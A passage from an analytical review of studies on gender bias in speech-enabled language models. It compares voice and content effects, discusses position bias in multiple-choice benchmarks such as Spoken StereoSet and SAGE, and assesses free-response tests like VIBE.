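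| Model | Professions, voice | Professions, name | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For the first three models, the voice had a significantly larger effect than the name on both professions and adjectives. GPT-4o Audio's choice of profession instead depended much more on the name, and the effects of voice and name on its choice of adjectives didn't differ significantly. A likely reason is that its training, which seems to make it refuse to state a speaker's gender, reduces the effect of the voice but not of the name. It refused again in Holtermann and colleagues' tests.

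These results reverse the pattern in *VoiceBBQ*, where LLaMA-Omni responded to the narrator's voice and Qwen2-Audio didn't. Qwen2-Audio shows a clear bias here, while the 14B version of LLaMA-Omni 2 shows no significant bias for either kind of term. The studies tested different versions of LLaMA-Omni, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be unwise to call either family sensitive or insensitive to voice in general.

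Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies the discrimination already present in text, which is correct for these prompts in three of the four models they compared. This doesn't show that voice matters more than words in general, because a first name is only one way text can reveal or suggest gender. The recordings also had no particular topic, whereas talk about childcare or engines gives a model another basis for guessing the speaker's gender.

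### When the words and the voice disagree

Liu and colleagues compared the effects of a speaker's words and voice on five speech-to-speech models, which take speech as input and reply in speech: GPT-4o Audio, Gemini 2.5 Live, GLM-4-Voice, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio 2 mini. A language model wrote first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin about stereotypically masculine, stereotypically feminine or neutral jobs and activities. None of the passages contained a word that revealed the speaker's gender. In Spanish, this meant that speakers could not describe themselves as *cansado* or *cansada*, the masculine and feminine forms of "tired".

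Each combination of language and stereotype had 10 passages. One male and one female synthetic voice read each passage, making 180 recordings. Synthesisers can read different texts with different expression, so the researchers first checked that a feminine topic didn't make a voice sound more feminine. Two gender classifiers identified the intended gender in every recording, and the researchers found no sign that the voices changed with the stereotype.

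Each model then had to classify the speaker's voice as male or female in one word. The table shows the share of answers that named the wrong gender. In the last three columns, the topic suggests the opposite gender to the voice, as when a man talks about working in a nursery.

| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Conflict, English | Conflict, Spanish | Conflict, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
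| GPT-4o Audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

A model that used only the voice would make no errors in any column, while one that used only the topic would be right whenever the topic matched the voice and wrong whenever they conflicted. GPT-4o Audio comes close to the second pattern, with an error rate of 2% when they matched and about 90% when they conflicted. It does make some use of the voice, because it was right for 71% of the neutral passages. If OpenAI did train it to avoid judging gender from voices, a prompt that requires a judgement might push it to rely on the topic, though nobody has tested this.

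When the topic and the voice suggested different genders, most answers followed the topic in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and language and the voice in 6. The other 2 were evenly split. Kimi-Audio followed the voice every time in English and Spanish, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that every model decides the speaker's gender from the content and not the voice is too strong. GLM-4-Voice got the speaker's gender wrong for 48% of the neutral passages, so it seems to have had trouble detecting it from the voice at all.

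A weaker claim holds up well: the topic had some influence on all five models. To measure it, the researchers fitted the equation

log odds of answering "female" = α + β × topic + γ × voice,

where the topic goes up by one step from masculine to neutral and by another from neutral to feminine. The odds ratio e^β is the factor by which one step multiplies the odds, with the voice held fixed. Pooled over the three languages, it was 24.3 for Gemini, 21.9 for GPT-4o Audio and between 1.7 and 3.4 for the others, and all five were significant.

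These ratios don't show how often a model errs. Gemini has the highest ratio, 24.3, but it got 80% of the conflicting English clips right. If its chance of calling a man female starts at 1%, multiplying the odds by 24.3 raises that chance to only about 20%. GPT-4o Audio has a slightly lower ratio but errs far more often, so the error rates are a better guide to what users would experience.

### Pronouns in summaries

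People rarely ask a voice assistant what gender they sound like. A more realistic risk is that it uses the wrong pronoun when it summarises a message or a meeting. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked the models for one-sentence summaries that referred to the speaker as "he" or "she", or the equivalent in Spanish or Mandarin.

Among GPT-4o Audio's summaries with a gendered pronoun, 8% used "she" when the topic was masculine, 22% when it was neutral and 52% when it was feminine. For Step-Audio 2, the shares were 26%, 58% and 86%. In both models the share rose for male and for female voices, so the topic affected the pronoun regardless of the speaker's voice. The effect was much smaller in GLM-4-Voice and Kimi-Audio.

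In English, Kimi-Audio named the speaker's gender correctly even when the topic suggested the opposite, but its English summaries used "she" by default, including for men. As in the *SAKURA* tests, a model that can name a speaker's gender may still not use it in the next task.

The prompt forced the models to choose a gender. When Liu and colleagues asked for a first-person paraphrase, only about 5% of replies used a gendered pronoun for the speaker, and none of the translations into English did. A product could avoid much of the problem by writing "the speaker".

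The error rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary conversation. The researchers kept the 10 most stereotyped passages for each language and gender, and most people don't talk for half a minute about a single topic that strongly suggests a gender. Each conflict figure in the table is also based on only about 20 recordings from two voices, so the differences between languages are uncertain. The gap between GPT-4o Audio's 2% and 90% is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

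### Why a steady output voice proves little

Liu and colleagues also looked for bias in the sound of the replies. For example, a model might read a man's words back in a slightly more feminine voice when he talks about a nursery, a stereotype that a transcript would not show. They combined pitch, formants and the scores of two gender classifiers into one index of how feminine a voice sounds, and subtracted the input's value from the output's. They then compared the results for neutral passages with those for passages whose topic and voice conflicted. The average difference was −0.018, with a margin of 0.020, which showed no sign of a shift towards the stereotype.

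For GLM-4-Voice, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio 2, this was bound to happen, because they produce every reply in one built-in voice.

GPT-4o Audio and Gemini generate their voices more flexibly. The researchers kept each model on a single voice setting, but its sound could still have shifted. Of 44 comparisons for these two models, 4 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 2. Three of the shifts were towards the stereotype and one was away from it, and none recurred in another task or language. This is limited evidence that the two models' voices are stable. It doesn't show that the models treat speakers fairly, because GPT-4o Audio misgendered the speaker of every English passage in which the topic and the voice conflicted.

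## What multiple-choice tests can and cannot show

In most of the studies described so far, the model chose from a short list of answers. This format works well for comparing voices because researchers can keep the words, the options and their order fixed. It measures how biased a model is less reliably, because an option's position in the list also affects the model's choice. A good score on one test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in another task.

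### From StereoSet to Spoken StereoSet

Many spoken bias tests take their format from *StereoSet*, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2021), a collection of about 17,000 items for text models. Each item has a context and three possible completions. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the completions are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) and "fish" (meaningless).

The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which a model prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The ideal is 50, but a model that chose at random would also score 50, so the test includes meaningless completions to check that the model understands the sentences. Text models of the time, such as GPT-2, scored between about 50 and 60, and those better at rejecting nonsense tended to have higher stereotype scores.

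Lin, Chen and Lee (2024) adapted the test for audio models in *Spoken Stereoset*. They rewrote the items in the first person and removed words that revealed the speaker's gender, so only the voice determines which completion is stereotypical. In one item, the speaker says, "We were seated at the bar." In one completion the group orders whiskey and talks politics, in another it orders Cosmopolitans and talks fashion, and the third is an unrelated sentence about a cotton backpack. The whiskey completion is stereotypical if the speaker is a man and anti-stereotypical if the speaker is a woman.

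Three male and three female synthetic voices read the contexts, which last 3.4 seconds on average. At least five American annotators listened to each recording and labelled the continuations, and the researchers dropped material on which fewer than half agreed. That left 2,847 items about gender. The models received the context as audio and the three continuations as text, in random order.

| Model | Stereotype score, audio | Stereotype score, transcript | Chose a relevant continuation, audio |
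|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 52.3 | 49.7 | 72% |
| LTU-AS | 48.7 | 49.6 | 60% |
| SALMONN 7B | 51.4 | 50.2 | 77% |
| SALMONN 13B | 49.9 | 50.9 | 78% |

Lin, Chen and Lee concluded that these models showed minimal gender bias. Sampling error alone gives each audio score a margin of about 2 points either way, so only Qwen-Audio's score is distinguishable from 50, and barely so.

The score does isolate the effect of the voice, as long as male and female voices read the same contexts equally often. Let m be the share of relevant answers that are male-typed when the speaker is a man, and f the same share when the speaker is a woman. Then

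score = 100 × [½m + ½(1 − f)] = 50 + 50(m − f).

A model that chooses whiskey for every speaker scores 50, because that choice counts as a stereotype for men and as the opposite for women. The same model would look heavily biased on the preference measure in Choi and colleagues' three-category test. Qwen-Audio scored 52.3, which means it gave male-typed continuations to men about 4.6 percentage points more often than to women.

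The formula also explains the transcript scores. Without a voice, m and f are equal, so the score has to be close to 50 however stereotyped the model's preferred continuations are. Lin, Chen and Lee take these scores as proof that text models are fair on this dataset when they have no information about the speaker, but the scores confirm little more than that the dataset is reasonably balanced.

Lin, Chen and Lee suggest that the audio scores were low because the models' training focused on the content of speech, leaving them poor at recognising who was speaking. They also warn that a low score doesn't show that a model is unbiased, and that their labels reflect American norms. Nadeem and colleagues gave a similar warning about the original test.

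Critics have also questioned the source material. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) found that bias benchmarks of this kind often lack a clear statement of what they measure, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes considerable noise in StereoSet itself.

### A preference for places in the list

Nadeem and colleagues calculated the probability a model assigned to each completion instead of showing it a list of options, so the completions had no order. The spoken version turned the items into multiple-choice questions, which gave the options an order and made position bias possible.

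Position bias can be extreme in text models. *JBBQ* (2024), a Japanese version of BBQ, has three options per question and puts the correct answer in each position equally often. The text model LLM-jp chose the first option 73% of the time. Its instruction-tuned version chose the first option 0.3% of the time and the third 79%. Further training can evidently reverse a position bias, as it may have done in LLaMA-Omni.

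Audio models also vary in which answer positions they favour. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues moved the correct answer around a list of four, and the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal changed by up to 24 percentage points. Phi-4-Multimodal favoured the first position and avoided the last, while Gemini 2.0 Flash generally favoured the last. The small model Voxtral-Mini avoided the last option when it received the questions as text and favoured it when it received them as speech.

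In *When Voice Matters*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) examined how this affects a test of gender bias. They gave Qwen2-Audio 732 items from Spoken StereoSet, half with male voices and half with female ones. In one item, the speaker says, "I am the twin's parent", and the options are about organising healthy meals, teaching the children to throw a football, and cats.

When given a plain instruction to choose a suitable continuation, Qwen2-Audio avoided the first option regardless of its content. It rarely chose the irrelevant option, so it could do the task to some extent.

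To separate position from content, the researchers fixed one kind of continuation in one place and shuffled the other two. For example, the stereotyped continuation would always be A, then always B, then always C. If only content mattered, it would score the same in all three places. If only position mattered, option A would score the same whether it held the stereotyped or the anti-stereotyped continuation. The results were closer to what position alone would produce, with both kinds of continuation scoring lowest when they came first.

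Qwen2-Audio still avoided the first option when the researchers labelled the options 1, 2 and 3, and they take this as evidence that the position mattered and not the letter. However, "A" and "1" both normally come first, so labelling the options C, A and B would have been a better test.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that a preference for particular letters was a main reason text models' answers change when the options are reordered. Removing the letters doesn't reliably help audio models. When Lin, Li and colleagues tried it, position bias remained and accuracy usually fell.

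The pattern also depended on the prompt. Two of the KTH team's four prompts asked Qwen2-Audio to resist stereotypes and included a worked example. With these prompts, the model's position preferences changed and it chose irrelevant options more often. The worked example's answer was C in one prompt and A in the other, which may have influenced the letters the model chose.

### How random order can hide a preference

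Spoken StereoSet controlled for position bias by putting the options in random order, although Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues write that it is unclear whether it did. Random order keeps a position bias from being mistaken for a stereotype on average, but the bias can still mask a stereotype that the model has.

Take a simplified case with two options. Let c be how many times as attractive the stereotype is as its opposite, and r how many times as attractive place B is as place A. If the two effects multiply, the chance that the model chooses the stereotype is

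c / (c + r) when the stereotype is A, and cr / (cr + 1) when it is B.

With c = 1.5 and no position bias (r = 1), the model chooses the stereotyped answer 60% of the time. If r is 4, it does so 27% of the time when that answer is option A and 86% when it is option B, an average of 56%. If r is 20, the figures are 7% and 97%, an average of 52%. The preference for the stereotype is the same in all three cases, but the average falls towards 50% because the model's choice depends increasingly on the answer's position.

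A score of 52 could therefore reflect a small preference, or a larger preference combined with a strong position bias. Nobody has measured the strength of position bias in the four models that Lin, Chen and Lee tested, so their results are stronger evidence against large effects of voice on these answers than against stereotyped associations.

Researchers can recover the preference if they record the probability the model assigns to each letter. In this example, the odds of choosing the stereotype are c/r in one order and cr in the other. The square root of their product is c, whatever the position bias, but averaging the percentages does not recover c.

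### Whether the position bias differs by voice

The KTH team also compared how often Qwen2-Audio chose A, B or C for male and female voices, combining the answers to all four prompts. They tested five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The difference was significant at every setting, with p-values from 0.000014 to 0.012. The team reports that the position bias was stronger for female voices.

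The difference was small. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, and for two groups it is

V = √(χ² / n),

where n is the number of answers. It ranged from 0.063 to 0.101. If there were only two options and the model chose each equally often overall, a V of 0.10 would mean that it chose option A for 55% of one gender and 45% of the other. A V of 0.063 would mean about 53% and 47%.

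The p-values overstate the evidence for even this small difference. For two groups and three options, p = e^(−χ²/2), so the published values of p and V imply that n was about 2,200 at each temperature. The test had only 732 recordings. Each could count up to four times, once for each prompt, but the χ² test assumes that answers are independent. If the model had given each recording the same answer under every prompt, the effective sample would be about 550 and none of the five results would be significant. The prompts did change the answers, so the effective sample is somewhere between 550 and 2,200.

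There were also only six voices. Six voices can be split into two groups of three in 10 ways, so even the largest possible difference between the groups would occur by chance 10% of the time. One unusual voice could account for much of the result.

Even if the difference is real, it is in which answer positions the model chose, and doesn't show that women received more stereotyped continuations than men. A stronger position bias for women would pull their stereotype score more strongly toward 50 than men's, making the test less sensitive to stereotyping of women.

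### Doctors, nurses and pronouns

In their second test, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used 15 scenarios about pairs of occupations. In one, a voice says, "I'm going to be late". The written question describes a phone call between a doctor and a nurse "because she was late" and asks who was late. Two male and two female voices read each scenario, making 60 recordings.

At the lowest temperature, Qwen2-Audio gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 0.767 for female voices and 0.600 for male voices. With 30 recordings per gender, this is equivalent to 23 stereotyped answers for female voices and 18 for male voices, a gap that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.17).

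But that comparison understates how much gender affected the answers. The stereotyped answer is the nurse for a woman and the doctor for a man, so the model chose the higher-status occupation for about 60% of the men and 23% of the women. That 37-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few recordings.

The written question contains "he" when the voice is male and "she" when it is female, so the gap could come entirely from the pronoun and not the voice. That would be content-triggered bias, which a text model would show without any audio. To isolate the effect of the voice, the researchers would have to remove the pronoun or pair each pronoun with both male and female voices.

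Telling the model to go against stereotypes lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer from 0.600 to 0.433 for men but raised it from 0.767 to 0.833 for women. In both cases, the model chose the nurse more often. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues call this test preliminary, which is reasonable given its small size.

### Training models to stereotype

A multiple-choice score is more useful if it reflects a general tendency. The same three researchers tested whether it does in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025). They trained audio models to give a particular kind of answer on one test, then checked whether the models behaved the same way on other tests and in longer replies. They reasoned that if a test measures a general tendency to stereotype, a model that learns to choose stereotypes on it should also become more stereotyped elsewhere.

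The researchers trained separate versions of Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni and LTU-AS to choose the stereotype, its opposite, or a neutral answer. The training added small sets of adjustable weights to each model's backbone and left the speech encoder unchanged.

The two multiple-choice tests were Spoken StereoSet and SAGE, an enlarged version of the occupational test with 20 voices and a third option, "Can't be determined". The researchers held back 285 Spoken StereoSet items and 120 of SAGE's ambiguous items for testing. In both tests, they randomised the order of the options and used voices that were new to the trained models.

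The models were nearly perfect on the test they had trained for. After Qwen2-Audio was trained to choose stereotypical answers on Spoken StereoSet, it chose them for 98.7% of the recordings with female voices and 98.5% of those with male voices. The words don't reveal the speaker's gender, so the model must have used the voice. Its original score was therefore not due to an inability to detect gender.

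The training transferred unevenly to the other test. The table gives the share of items on which Qwen2-Audio chose the option stereotyped as female, such as the dinner preparations or the nurse. Perfect transfer would produce 100% for female speakers and 0% for male speakers after stereotyped training, and the reverse after anti-stereotyped training.

| Training on the other test | Spoken StereoSet, women | Spoken StereoSet, men | SAGE, women | SAGE, men |
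|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 50% | 68% | 27% |
| To choose stereotypes | 57% | 59% | 87% | 13% |
| To choose the opposite | 58% | 59% | 70% | 53% |

Training on SAGE had almost the same effect on Spoken StereoSet whether the model was trained to stereotype or to do the opposite. It chose female-typed continuations slightly more often for all speakers. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues describe the results between tests as partial transfer, but there is no sign of transfer from SAGE to Spoken StereoSet.

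Training on Spoken StereoSet transferred to SAGE. The gap between women and men was 42 points before training. It grew to 73 when the model learned to stereotype and shrank to 17 when it learned the opposite.

The pronouns could explain this asymmetry. SAGE's written questions contain "he" or "she", so a model can learn to answer them perfectly without using the voice, but what it learns doesn't help on Spoken StereoSet, which has no pronouns. A model trained on Spoken StereoSet has to learn to use the voice, which is also available in SAGE. If so, the failure to transfer is partly due to a flaw in SAGE.

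For the other models, training on one test carried over less to the other. After LLaMA-Omni learned to choose stereotypes on Spoken StereoSet, its rate of stereotyped answers for women on SAGE fell from 70% to 57%. After it learned to give neutral answers on SAGE, it declined to answer most Spoken StereoSet questions, usually with "D: None of the above", which wasn't one of the options. LTU-AS was poorly suited to the experiment because, even before training, it chose the irrelevant continuation about a quarter of the time, roughly as often as the stereotyped one.

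### From letters to longer replies

The researchers also wrote four tasks that call for answers of about 100 words. In the therapy task, the speaker says they cry after work every day and asks for no particular kind of help, and the model suggests what to do next. In the career task, the speaker is interested in medicine and helping people. The interview task is to decide whether to promote the speaker to a senior executive post and at what salary, between $40,000 and $400,000. The last task is to write a bedtime story about the speaker.

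Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each reply from 1 to 5 on three qualities, without being given the speaker's gender. For career advice, these were the status of the suggested job, whether the reply leaned towards nursing or being a doctor, and how concrete the plan was.

If training against stereotypes had carried over, women should have received more endorsement as leaders and less emotional reassurance than before, and the reverse should have happened for men. Some scores moved modestly in the intended direction, others didn't change, and a few moved in the opposite direction. After anti-stereotyped or neutral training, models still sometimes suggested nursing to women and administrative or leadership roles in healthcare to men.

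Three people checked the automatic judge on 60 replies, which had 180 scores in total. They agreed with the judge 85.7% of the time and with one another 75.2% of the time. This is reasonable support for the judge, but the checkers rated how far they agreed with its scores rather than scoring the replies themselves. That is an easier standard for the judge to meet, since a checker who accepts a 3 might also have accepted a 4.

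The tasks could miss fairly large effects. The 80 spoken prompts give each task only 10 female and 10 male voices. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The interview task is also limited because the candidate has only two months' experience as a secretary. If a model sensibly rules out a senior executive job for anyone with that record, its answers have little room to differ between male and female voices.

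### Why failed transfer is not proof of inconsistency

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests are poor predictors of longer replies. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that training a model to choose the right multiple-choice answers doesn't reliably change its longer replies. This is a useful warning to developers, who might otherwise take a better benchmark score as evidence that they had fixed the problem.

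Models that weren't trained on a multiple-choice test may still behave consistently between the test and their ordinary replies. If a teacher drills pupils on the answers to one vocabulary test, their scores will stop predicting how well they read, but the scores of pupils who weren't drilled may still predict it well. Similarly, a model trained on a multiple-choice test can learn a rule for choosing letters that has little connection with whatever produces stereotypes in its ordinary replies. LLaMA-Omni seems to follow such a rule when it chooses "None of the above".

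The models' results before training are more relevant, and they differ between tests. On Spoken StereoSet, Qwen2-Audio chose female-typed continuations about equally often for women and men, and LLaMA-Omni chose them slightly more often for men. On SAGE, both models had a gap of 42 points between women and men. But SAGE supplies a pronoun and Spoken StereoSet doesn't, so a model that consistently stereotypes by pronoun and ignores the voice would produce the same results.

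The direct way to test whether short tests predict performance on realistic tasks is to compare many untrained models on both. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) did this for seven text models in *Bias in Language Models*, comparing three short tests of gender and occupation with bedtime stories, user profiles and exercises for learners of English. The least biased model on the short tests was also the least biased on the longer tasks no more often than expected by chance.

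That is better evidence against relying on short tests, although with seven models a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant. The longer tasks were also largely uncorrelated with one another, so a model that writes fair bedtime stories may still write stereotyped user profiles. Nobody has run a comparable study on a large set of untrained audio models.

### What controlled comparisons can still establish

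Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* that researchers should reform multiple-choice testing rather than abandon it. They accept that it is a poor way to test subjective or generative tasks. Its main advantage for bias research is that researchers can keep the spoken words, the options and their order the same for every speaker. If a model then gives different letters to a man and a woman, the order of the options can't be the reason.

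*Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, a large multiple-choice study by Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), tested nine audio models on exam questions in English, Chinese and Korean. The questions were spoken in a male and a female synthetic voice, with the options in their original order and reversed. In the published scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, reversing the options lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points across the seven accents, and the average difference between the male and female voices was 0.2 points.

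This is good evidence that the speaker's gender barely affected Gemini's overall accuracy on these questions. It is weaker evidence that the voice had no effect on individual answers, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Across the models, agreement between answers to the male and female versions was only moderate to substantial, at roughly 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

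Reversing the order of the options also lowered Gemini's score more with the female voice (3.5 points) than with the male voice (1.7 points), and the drop was larger for the female voice in six of the seven accents. This resembles the stronger position bias that the KTH team found for women. But Wei and colleagues used only one voice of each gender, so the cause could be any difference between those two voices.

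When the options are in random order, a multiple-choice test can still show a consistent difference between voices or an average preference for stereotyped content, because random placement could create either only by chance. It can't reliably show the size of that preference, because position bias pulls the measured value towards zero. It also can't establish that a model is unbiased, because a model that always chose option B would score as perfectly unbiased.

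The same caution applies to the high overlap scores in the three-category test, because position bias could have hidden a difference between male and female voices. It can't have created one, since both got the options in the same order.

Researchers could improve these tests with little extra work by running every order of the answer options instead of relying on a random one. A question with two options has only two orders, and one with three has six. Lin, Li and colleagues ran all 24 orders for each four-option question. When they took the majority answer across these, Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 43% to 52%, and some models changed places in the ranking. A majority vote suits questions with a correct answer, but for questions about stereotypes, researchers would do better to keep the probabilities from each order, because a vote would discard the small differences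 between voices that they are looking for.

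## What models say when they answer freely

People who talk to a voice assistant usually get a few sentences of advice rather than a choice from a list. Several teams have compared audio models' unrestricted replies to male and female voices. When the task is to say something about the speaker, the replies change with the voice, sometimes a lot. When the speaker asks an ordinary question, replies to men and women differ less consistently.

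### VIBE

Lin and colleagues gave 12 audio models 7,442 clips of 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women, speaking the same 12 neutral sentences. They paired each clip with one of five written tasks. To calculate the score, they compared how often attributes such as an occupation or a hobby occurred in the replies to men and to women.

| Task | What the model has to write | Mean score | Lowest model | Highest model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
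|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby advice | Three hobbies or activities the speaker might enjoy | 14.02 | 2.45 | 45.87 (DeSTA) | 20.19 |
| Story | A short story about an imaginary person, with job, education, family and personality | 12.10 | 1.66 | 37.96 (Qwen2-Audio) | 7.17 |
| Personal shopper | A sales associate's profile of a customer, with department and budget | 10.56 | 3.72 | 28.79 (DeSTA) | 14.60 |
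| Casting | A casting director's memo on an actor's billing, role and romantic appeal | 6.07 | 0.57 | 22.23 (DeSTA) | 11.48 |
| Candidate review | An HR manager's view of a candidate's competence, style, fit and pay | 1.93 | 0.36 | 7.09 (DeSTA) | 1.20 |

All 12 models had a statistically significant gender difference on each of the first four tasks, and five had one on candidate review. Lin and colleagues tested for significance by shuffling the gender labels among the actors, and they corrected for the 120 comparisons they made across gender and accent. A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter much, as with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's casting score of 0.57.

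DeSTA raises the averages. Without it, the mean for hobby advice falls from 14 to about 11, and the median model scores about 10.

### Reading the scores

With two groups, the score is the percentage of probability that would have to move from some answers to others to make the two distributions equal. Suppose a model suggests one hobby to each speaker, in these proportions:

| Hobby | Men | Women | Difference |
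|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Martial arts | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Baking | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Yoga | 10% | 30% | 20 |

The differences add up to 80, and the score is half of that, 40. To give men the same advice as women, the model would have to move 20% of its suggestions from hiking to baking and another 20% from martial arts to yoga. The remaining 60% of the two distributions already overlaps.

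DeSTA's hobby suggestions score 46 on Lin and colleagues' measure, which means that 54% of them are common to both groups. Lin and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the distribution for one group "barely overlaps" with the other.

Another way to read the score is to imagine someone who sees one suggested hobby and has to guess whether the speaker was a man or a woman. If the two are equally common, the best possible guesser is right with probability

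½ + score / 200.

The figure is 73% for DeSTA, 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and 51% for the average candidate review, which is barely above chance. DeSTA's bias is large, but its advice to male and female speakers still overlaps considerably.

The exact scores depend on some choices in the analysis. The score excludes any value that appears fewer than ten times, because rare values inflate the differences. Setting this threshold anywhere from 1 to 40 changed the scores but hardly affected the models' ranking for gender. The extractor can also record one activity under several near-identical names, which tends to raise the score.

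### What the models suggested

A model that suggested martial arts to women and baking to men would get the same score as one that did the reverse, so someone has to read the replies to see whether they follow a stereotype. Lin and colleagues did this for DeSTA. It suggested cooking or baking and yoga or meditation more often to women, and hiking, martial arts and playing an instrument more often to men.

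As a shopper's guide, it directed women towards accessories, cosmetics and designer handbags, and men towards electronics and menswear. The menswear is debatable, because it is reasonable to guess that men's clothes would fit a man, though he might be buying a present. No similar reasoning justifies directing men towards electronics.

In its stories, DeSTA more often made the main character a nurse, waitress or librarian when the speaker's voice was female, and a mechanic or jazz musician when it was male. But Lin and colleagues also told the models to state the character's gender, race and age. If a model gives men male characters and women female ones, a stereotype in its text backbone could produce the difference in jobs without further influence from the voice. The user would still get a stereotyped story, but the bias would be partly content-triggered. That part would be easy to isolate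 by fixing the character's gender in the prompt.

### Prompts that invite a guess

In the hobby task, Lin and colleagues told the models to base their suggestions on the "implicit context from the audio". The actor speaks only a neutral sentence, so there is little context apart from how the person sounds. In the shopping task, they told the models to profile the customer instantly and trust their gut, and in the casting task, to be blunt and not hedge. These prompts strongly encourage stereotyping. A user who wants a hobby would normally say something about their free time, and with that information a model might rely much less on the voice.

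The prompts can't fully explain the bias, because every model received the same ones. On hobbies, DeSTA scored 45.87, while Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 2.45, meaning it gave men and women nearly the same suggestions. The results are best read as a measure of what models do when a prompt encourages guessing, and they probably overstate the bias in conversations where the model has more information.

It's also unclear which feature of the voices the models responded to. Shuffling the actors rules out a chance split of the 91 people as the cause, but not a systematic difference in how the men and women performed. For instance, the women may have made anger sound less threatening.

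Low scores also need careful interpretation because, as Lin and colleagues warn, a model may give nearly everyone a stock answer. Their accent results contain good evidence of this. In that test, 406 people from six language backgrounds read the same paragraph, and four models, including Gemini, scored exactly 0.00 on candidate review. Six groups of varied replies would almost never match to two decimal places, so those models must have given essentially the same assessment to everyone. This is unsurprising when the "interview response" is a set text with no information about the candidate's work. The low gender scores on the same task are therefore weak evidence that these models would treat real candidates fairly.

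### Profiles of two speakers

Holtermann and colleagues tested free writing in addition to their two-option test. They gave a model two recordings of the same words, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked for a short profile of each speaker in a fictional scenario about power, science or a career. They then looked for words the model used much more for one gender.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the strongest differences. The odds of "analytical" appearing were about 10.8 times as high in profiles of men as in profiles of women, and the odds of "authoritative" appearing were about 9.8 times as high. In profiles of women, the odds were about 6.0 times as high for "engaging" and 5.4 times as high for "collaborative".

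*Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, a recent open model from Nvidia. A separate language model picked out the adjectives without access to the recordings or the speakers' genders. All three audio models described men and women in stereotyped terms before the researchers tried to correct the bias.

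The design makes differences more likely than they would be in normal use. The model receives a man and a woman together and has to choose which of them better suits each of two contrasting roles. Once it has made one of them the leader, describing that person as "authoritative" follows naturally. When someone talks to an assistant alone, the model has no speaker of the other gender to compare them with. Still, these models did not assign the roles at random, as a model with no stereotype would.

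### When the speaker asks a question

*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to how people use assistants. It used 40 questions about everyday problems, such as asking for a raise, renting a flat, getting a refund or dealing with a difficult coworker, and added a version of each with hesitations. All 80 were recorded with voice cloning in 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six English accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British. Three models (LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni) each answered all 960 recordings, giving 2,880 replies.

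Gemini 3 Flash rated each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, using only the text of the question and reply. The Eastern European woman got the least helpful replies, averaging 3.15, compared with about 3.53 for the Eastern European man. The southern British woman had the highest average, 3.62. Among the Latin American voices, the man averaged 0.18 higher than the woman, while among the US and British voices, the woman averaged higher.

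So there was no general tendency to help men more. The one large gap was within the Eastern European accent, and since each accent had a single man and a single woman, that gap is a difference between two people. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues suspect it comes from gender combined with accent, but they acknowledge that it could also come from something peculiar to either voice or to the way the program cloned it. Telling these explanations apart would require more Eastern European speakers rather than more replies.

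Gender stereotyping is also a doubtful explanation for part of the gap, given the models' abilities. LFM2-Audio and OmniVinci produced 875 of the 879 replies rated 1 or 2. LFM2-Audio identified the speaker's gender in only 50% of a sample of recordings, no better than chance, and its transcripts had an error rate of 57% for the Eastern European voices, against 15% for the British ones. Some of those errors occurred because it answered the question instead of transcribing it. A model that misunderstands a question will give worse advice whether or not it stereotypes women. Bias is a more plausible explanation for OmniVinci's low-rated replies, since it transcribed the Eastern European voices well and identified the speaker's gender correctly 78% of the time. Qwen3-Omni identified gender correctly in 98% of cases and gave only four low-rated replies.

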